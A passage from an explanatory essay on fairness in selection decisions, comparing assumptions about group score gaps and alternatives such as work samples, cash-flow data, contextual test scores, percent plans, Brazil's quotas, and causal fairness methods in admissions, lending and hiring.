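- **"We're all equal"**: the groups have nearly the same real qualities, so a gap in scores comes from the way people acquired or showed them.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, that group will seem to reoffend more even if it doesn't. Someone who assumes arrest records accurately measure reoffending will then support longer sentences for the group's members.

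Friedler and colleagues prove that the two assumptions call for different rules. Under the first, the fair rule treats people with similar scores similarly, and equalising the groups' results would be unfair to some individuals. Under the second, a rule that gives the groups similar results avoids discrimination, and treating similar scores similarly does not. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions can't both be true when groups have different scores. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) concludes that the supposed conflict between fairness to individuals and to groups is a disagreement about these assumptions.

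The table applies each assumption to the same scores for groups A and B. Because the truth may lie between these assumptions, it also includes a case in which group B's real average is 0.2 lower and poor schools lower its scores by another 0.3. In each case, the cutoffs either require the same expected real quality from both groups or treat the scores themselves as real quality.

| Assumption | Cutoff, group A | Cutoff, group B | Accepted, group A | Accepted, group B |
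|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores reflect real differences | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Groups are equal underneath | 1 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Part of the gap is real | 1 | 0.75 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

All three rows fit the same scores, so a selector can't use the scores to choose between them. Later results, such as loan repayments, help if the selector can measure them fairly, but they can't show how much talent people had at birth.

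"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college may accept that groups differ in achievement and still treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things pupils don't control, such as neighbourhood schools. They connect this to Roemer's question of when society should level the playing field. A college that thinks admission is the time to do so should treat the groups as equal, while one that thinks only applicants' own efforts should count by then may take the scores at face value. The second position is hard to defend for 17-year-olds whose schools were still unequal the year before.

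### Four questions for a selector

A selector can apply these arguments by asking four questions about an input:

1. *What is the target?* Formal equality gives a reason to select on an input only if it helps to measure something the place requires.
2. *Does the input measure the target equally well in each group?* This tests the assumption that what you see is what you get.
3. *Is the place for someone who is ready now, or for someone who will be taught?* If the selector will teach people, their past schooling matters less and their potential matters more.
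4. *Is there a better measure?* If another input predicts as well and depends less on unequal schooling, the selector has little to say against Hellman's principle.

The answers differ a great deal between decisions:

| | Surgeon's licence | Mortgage | Training scheme | Scholarship for hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Operating safely | Repaying the loan | Performance after training | Effort |
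| Usual input | Examinations | Income and credit score | School test scores | Grades |
| Equally good in each group? | Patients' results can show | Income mostly; credit scores less so | Probably not | No |
| Ready now or taught? | Ready now | Ready now | Taught | Neither: a reward for past work |
| Better measure | Supervised operations | The applicant's own cash flow and payments | A short trial of the teaching | Rank among pupils with similar circumstances |

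A medical board should not lower the pass mark for a surgeon who went to a bad school, since that would put patients at risk. Unlike a college place, a licence isn't scarce, so the board can offer her extra training and another attempt without taking anything from other candidates. The board can judge her skill better by watching her operate than by looking at which medical school she attended.

Income is a sound basis for a mortgage decision, because payments start straight away and the borrower is also harmed if she can't make them. But this doesn't justify setting the minimum income far above what she needs to make the payments. Credit scores need more care, because Blattner and Nelson found that they are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. It may be better for lenders to consider more information about these applicants, such as regular rent payments, than to lower the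 standard.

A cutoff on school test scores is hardest to justify for a training scheme. In the earlier example, once members of group B had caught up, they outperformed members of group A with the same score. This holds only if the scheme is long enough for them to catch up. A six-month course in electronics can't make up for four years of missing mathematics, so its organisers have to add teaching in the basics or require them at the start. A trial week would show how quickly applicants learn, although people with better schooling may have a head start.

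Grades are hardest to justify for the scholarship for hard work, though such awards usually rely on them. Ranking applicants against others from the same school and similar families would be fairer, but the winners would still owe part of their rank to talent and luck. Statements about hours of study or paid work are easy to exaggerate, and they favour applicants who get help writing them. A donor who can't measure effort would do better to call the award a prize for achievement, or to give the money to the students who need it most.

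## What can be used instead, and at what cost?

A lender that stops using college default rates, or an employer that drops a degree requirement, still has to choose among applicants. Some replacements better measure what the lender or employer is selecting for. Others keep the same credentials but change how they are interpreted or the model that combines them. A government can also spend more on schools, long before anyone applies.

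### Work samples

An employer can test applicants with a *work sample*, which is made of tasks from the job, such as finding the fault in an engine or answering an angry customer. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pooled decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. Work samples had a correlation of about 0.33 with performance, close to the 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale, had the highest correlation, at 0.42.

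Black applicants scored about two thirds of a standard deviation below white applicants on work samples, but only about a quarter below them in structured interviews. A gap on work samples is not surprising if schools or earlier employers taught some people less. In the example of groups A and B, suppose an employer finds a perfect test of skill and accepts everyone with a skill of 1 or more. If poor schooling lowered group B's scores on the old test but not its skill, 13% of each group will now pass. If it lowered group B's skill, 13% of group A and 5% of group B will pass. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is then 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.42 under the noisy test, because nobody passes by luck anymore.

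Work samples also take time to run. An employer with 500 applicants can't watch 500 people repair an engine, so it usually tests a shortlist. If it draws up the shortlist by degree, it rejects the people the work sample would have helped most before they can take it. Take-home tasks take less of the employer's time, but they favour people with free evenings, and AI models can now do many of them.

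### Cash-flow data

The nearest equivalent in lending is cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving an applicant's bank account. It shows whether her pay arrives regularly and whether she runs out of money before the end of the month. *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), by the research organisation FinRegLab, examined six lenders that used such data. The data generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and the two together did better than either alone. The lenders' records covered only people who had received loans, so the result may not hold for applicants they refused.

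Cash-flow data would help most with new borrowers, for whom a college's default rate is otherwise most informative. In the earlier example of colleges P and Q, suppose that bank records now let the lender classify correctly 90% of the borrowers with stable finances and 90% of those with unstable finances:

| What the lender knows about a new borrower | Chance of default, college P | Chance of default, college Q |
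|---|---|---|
| College only | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| College, and bank records that look stable | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| College, and bank records that look unstable | 20.0% | 12.0% |

Half of college P's borrowers drop from 12% to 4% without first building up years of payments. The other half look worse than before. Some of them will have low balances because their parents had no savings to give them, so bank records also reflect past discrimination, even though they describe the borrower's own finances.

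Using bank statements reduces applicants' privacy, since a statement can reveal illness, religion and much else that a lender has no business knowing. Some applicants have no statement to show. In a 2023 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 10.6% of Black households and 1.9% of white households had no bank account.

### Reading a score in context

A college can keep using test scores but compare each one with the scores of other pupils at the same school. Suppose two applicants each score 1250 on the SAT. A quarter of pupils score above 1050 at the first applicant's school, and a quarter score above 1400 at the second's. The first applicant is 200 points above their school's figure and the second is 150 below. Bastedo, Umbricht and colleagues (2023) found, using data on 2.3 million students in a Midwestern state, that grades and test scores measured against the school are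 strongly associated with success in college.

The College Board began supplying this information to admissions officers in 2016, through a tool first called the Environmental Context Dashboard. The dashboard showed the applicant's SAT score beside the range at her high school. It also rated her school and neighbourhood from 1 to 100 for disadvantage, using facts such as family income, crime and housing stability, and combined the two ratings into one figure. Journalists called this an "adversity score". The College Board's chief executive, David Coleman, later told the Associated Press that the single number had been a mistake. The revised tool, renamed Landscape, showed several separate measures.

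In *Admitting Students in Context* (2022), Bastedo, Bell and colleagues tested the dashboard at eight universities. Admissions officers reread real applications from earlier years, and a random selection of the files included the dashboard. At universities that already weighed many aspects of an application, officers who saw the dashboard were more likely to recommend applicants from disadvantaged places. Officers also favoured applicants who had far outscored their schoolmates, mainly those from high schools that sent the university few applicants.

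The officers were also more generous to disadvantaged applicants in the experiment than they had been in the original decisions, even without the dashboard. Taking part seems to have prompted them to use clues already in the file. They knew nobody's place depended on their answers, so the experiment can't show what they would do when admitting a real class.

*Can better information on applicants' backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?*, a Brookings article by current and former College Board researchers, summarises their later study of real admissions decisions. They compared decisions on 3.7 million applicants at 43 colleges before and after the colleges gained access to Landscape. For applicants from the most disadvantaged backgrounds, the chance of admission rose by 5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Because there were few such applicants, the admitted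 class changed only modestly, with 8.7% more students from the most disadvantaged third of backgrounds and 2.4% fewer from the least disadvantaged third.

These students' chance of enrolling did not change across the 43 colleges as a whole, so most of the students who got the extra offers went elsewhere. At nine colleges, their chance of enrolling rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, and most of those colleges had also used Landscape to award scholarships.

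Landscape's ratings were group averages, like a college's default rate, so a surgeon's son at a poor rural high school got the same ratings as his poorest classmate. The error is less serious when a college uses the average to favor an applicant than when a lender uses it to charge a borrower more. But college places are limited, so favoring the wrong applicant still puts others at a disadvantage.

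The College Board announced in September 2025 that it would discontinue Landscape. The College Board's *An Update on Landscape* attributes the decision to changes in federal and state policy on demographic and geographic information in admissions, and notes that the tool never used data on race. Blavity reports that Students for Fair Admissions, which won the case against Harvard, had been reviewing the tool. The Trump administration was also threatening universities' funding over diversity policies.

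Colleges can still collect the same facts themselves, and some prestigious ones have since enrolled record numbers of low-income students (Binkley, 2025, *Elite colleges' new affirmative action*). But the legal risk may grow, because in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, that require higher test scores from pupils at richer schools. The justices will consider whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targets it must show that the policy harmed it disproportionately (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

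### Rank within a school

A simpler rule is to compare pupils only with others at their own school and admit the best from each. Texas adopted this rule in 1997, after a court ended race-conscious admissions there. Its Top Ten Percent plan guaranteed pupils whose grades put them in the top tenth of their class a place at any public university in the state, including the selective University of Texas at Austin.

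*Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2020) follows both the pupils who gained from the plan and those it displaced. Schools had not systematically reported class rank before 1998, so the researchers used a model to predict who would have been in the top tenth. The likely winners were high-ranking pupils at schools that had sent almost nobody to Austin. The likely losers were good pupils outside the top tenth at schools that had sent many. The table shows how each group's results changed, compared with pupils the plan hardly affected.

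| | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Attended UT Austin | +5.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Attended any public four-year college in Texas | +6.6 points | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Earned a bachelor's degree within six years | +3.7 points | −0.1 points (not significant) |
| Earnings 9–11 years after high school | +5.5% | no sign of a loss |
| Earnings 13–15 years after high school | no effect | no effect |

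About 74% of the students whom the plan brought to Austin graduated, compared with 75% of all Austin students. The students they displaced went to less selective colleges and graduated just as often. Black and colleagues suggest, but cannot prove, that students from richer schools have families who help them succeed at any college, while other students depend more on the college itself.

The evidence for a gain in earnings is weaker than the evidence for a gain in degrees. The earnings gain is not statistically significant when measured in dollars, and it disappears by the second period. However, about half of the "likely winners" were not in the top tenth, so the effect on those who actually gained a guarantee was at least twice as large as the table shows.

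Much of the benefit of Texas's Top Ten Percent plan came from pupils learning that they would get in. *Transparency and Percent Plans* (Kapor, 2025) estimates that this information accounts for two thirds of the plan's effect on whether top-tenth pupils attended one of the state's two leading universities. Admission by essays and recommendation letters lets a college consider more about each applicant, but it leaves good pupils at unfamiliar schools unsure of their chances, and many don't apply. The pupils the plan drew in got college grades 0.71 points higher than those they displaced, according to NBER's *Effects of Texas' Top Ten Percent College Admissions Plan* (2024). They were only slightly more likely to belong to a racial minority, partly because the guaranteed places raised the standard for everybody else, which pushed out some minority applicants.

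Under California's narrower version, the University of California guaranteed a place on at least one campus to the top 4% of each high school's pupils from 2001 to 2011, and four campuses (San Diego, Davis, Irvine and Santa Barbara) gave them a large advantage in admission. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2021) compared applicants just above the cutoff with otherwise similar applicants just below it. The policy moved more than a tenth of barely eligible applicants from weaker high schools to one of the four campuses. Their average SAT score was at the 12th percentile among their new classmates, yet 75% graduated, compared with 77% of students at those campuses generally.

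Bleemer estimated that the move raised their chance of a degree within five years by 30 percentage points and their annual pay in their mid-twenties by up to $25,000. The pay figure is for Davis alone, as the estimates for the other campuses were too imprecise to confirm any gain. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity*, the 2024 version of the paper, reports that annual pay in the late twenties rose by over $1,000 for each percentage point by which the new college's graduation rate exceeded the old one's, or over $10,000 for a rate 10 points higher. This gain is far larger than the Texas study found, and the estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff.

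Neither study supports the fear that pupils with lower scores will fail at selective colleges. But class-rank plans bring in more disadvantaged pupils only because schools are so unequal, and they do nothing for a talented pupil who ranks just below the cutoff at a poor school. California's plan moved about 600 students a year. Lenders and employers have no equivalent of class rank.

### Brazil's reserved places

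A 2012 Brazilian law requires federal universities to reserve half of their places for pupils from public schools, with shares within that half for low-income families and for Black, mixed-race and Indigenous pupils. Applicants take a national exam and compete only with others in their category. This resembles Roemer's approach of ranking people within "types", or groups who share similar circumstances.

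Otero, Barahona and Dobbin (2021), in *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admission Systems*, used exam cutoffs to estimate the effect of one more reserved place. Measured by the quality of the degree course students were attending four years later, the beneficiary's gain was 1.6 times the displaced student's loss. For the policy as a whole, their model predicts incomes 1.16% higher in the groups that could use the quotas and 0.93% lower in the others. The policy was therefore close to a transfer of income with no overall loss, but the displaced students did lose out, unlike in Texas. These income figures are predicted from the courses people took, not from observed long-term earnings. American universities could copy the income and public-school quotas but not the racial ones.

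### Searching for a fairer model

A selector can also keep its data and look for another model. Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while accepting different people. To see why, suppose that a selector has two test scores for everyone in groups A and B. Both have the same amount of random noise, but poor schooling lowered group B's results only on the first test, and had no effect on real skill. Each model below accepts 15.9% of group A:

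| Model | Correlation with performance, within each group | Accepted, group B |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 0.89 | 6.7% |
| Second test only | 0.89 | 15.9% |
| Average of both | 0.94 | 10.3% |

Replacing the first model with the second has no downside. Choosing between the second and the third is harder, because averaging the tests cancels out some of the luck but brings back half of the first test's bias. Upstart and its monitor failed to agree on this kind of choice.

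Developers search for less discriminatory models by removing inputs one at a time, changing the training settings, or adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity that the model minimises. A model found this way may look better only by chance. If a lender tries 100 models that all have a true approval ratio of 0.80, and its test data measure the ratio with a typical error of 0.02, the best will appear to have a ratio of about 0.85. The lender needs fresh data to find out whether the improvement is real. For this reason, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition of a better alternative can work, and that courts will have to ask what search was reasonable. They also show that finding the best alternative is a hard computing problem in theory, but that this is a weak obstacle.

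### Blocking some paths and keeping others

Causal methods try to remove the effect of past discrimination from a decision without removing everything correlated with race. They start from a diagram like this one:

```
race → school funding → skill → income → decision
race → school funding → college attended → decision
```

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. To apply this, a developer:

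1. estimates from the person's file the things about her that race did not affect;
2. works out what her file would have contained if only her race had been different;
3. checks that the model gives both files the same prediction.

The rule blocks every path from race to the decision. In a test that predicted law students' first-year grades from admission scores, models that followed the rule had errors 5% or 6% larger than those of a model that used all the data, including race and sex.

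*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) lets the developer mark some variables as *resolving*, meaning that influence passing through them is acceptable. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) corrects a person's data only along the paths the developer has labelled unfair.

The hypothetical applicant scores 640 on a lender's model that requires 655. If her school had been equally funded, she would have had 6 more points for income and 10 more for her college.

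| Paths blocked | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | Refused |
| College attended | 650 | Refused |
| College attended and income | 656 | Accepted |

The mathematics produces each of these results, but someone must still decide which paths are fair, and that is the disagreement the method was supposed to settle. Blocking the income path treats the applicant as earning money she doesn't have, which is a poor basis for a loan but might be a good one for a scholarship. The method is useful because it makes the choice explicit, so a lender that draws an arrow from college to its decision has to defend it.

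Some critics object to the first arrow, the one from race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), a law professor and sociologist, argues that race partly consists of how society treats people, so one could not change a person's race and leave the rest of the person the same. That objection has less force against an arrow from a school's budget, which a legislature could have changed.

A second problem is that anyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would almost always prefer some policy that ignores the common causal definitions of fairness to one that satisfies them. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. Under one definition, a college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their preparation.

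The methods also need a correct causal diagram, which data alone rarely provide. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a model, *FairPFN*, on many artificial data sets with known causal structures. Given a new data set and no diagram, it removed the effects of group membership about as well as methods given more information. This is progress on estimation, but nobody knows the true effect for real applicants, so a lender couldn't check that the model had removed the right amount. Most of these methods also adjust for race explicitly, which the law limits.

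### Leaving the input out

Dropping an input is the easiest change, but a model can often rebuild it from the others. Suppose a lender removes the college from its data and refits its model. Former students of college P have a 12% chance of default and those of college Q have 4%. In one town, 80% of applicants went to P and 20% to Q, and in another town the shares are reversed. The town added nothing to the predictions while the college was in the data. Now the model assigns a risk of 10.4% to the first town and 5.6% to the second, a gap 60% as large as the one between the colleges. A graduate of Q who lives in the first town is now assigned a 10.4% risk instead of 4%, because most applicants in her town went to P.

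The reconstruction gets better with more inputs. If the town, the employer and the type of degree each indicate the right college 80% of the time, independently of one another, then a person has a 98% chance of having attended college P when all three indicate it, and the model will give her a risk of 11.9%. A developer can test for this by trying to predict the dropped input from the remaining ones.

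Removing an input can hurt the people the removal was meant to help, if that input set them apart from their group. Black borrowers miss payments more often on average, so a lender might consider dropping payment records. In the earlier example, a borrower from college P with ten clean years has a 2.7% chance of default. Without the record, the lender sees only the college, and her estimated risk rises to 12%. A borrower from college Q with the same record goes from 2.1% to 4%. The loss of accuracy falls mainly on good payers from the disadvantaged college. Dropping the college and keeping the payment record has the opposite effect, so the order in which a lender removes inputs matters a great deal.

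### Acting earlier

All these changes leave people's schooling as it is, whereas more money for schools would change it. Based on the earlier estimates, if the hypothetical applicant's school had spent 10% more throughout her childhood, she would probably earn about $4,400 more every year. In a district that spends $14,000 per pupil, the extra spending would cost about $17,000 per pupil over twelve years. As a rough comparison, the difference in loan price between Howard and New York University graduates in the test of Upstart's model was $3,499 on a single loan.

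The return on the spending is uncertain. Her extra pay would match the cost in about four years at the central estimate, but it would take more than 40 years at the bottom of the plausible range.

Percent plans cost almost nothing but reach few people. Suppose the Texas plan affects the top 100 pupils in a poor district with 1,000 pupils in a year group. If it raises their attendance at four-year public colleges by 6.6 percentage points, about seven more go. Spending an extra $1,000 a year on each of the 1,000 pupils for four years would cost $4 million and, based on Jackson and Mackevicius's average estimate, send 28 more to college. The hundreds who don't go would also learn more.

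School spending takes a long time to work. A child who starts first grade in 2026 will be 38 in 2058, and nothing spent on her will help people applying for loans this year. Only changing the selection rules can help them. Those rules also affect how much school spending achieves, as the pupils of the Rosenwald schools found.
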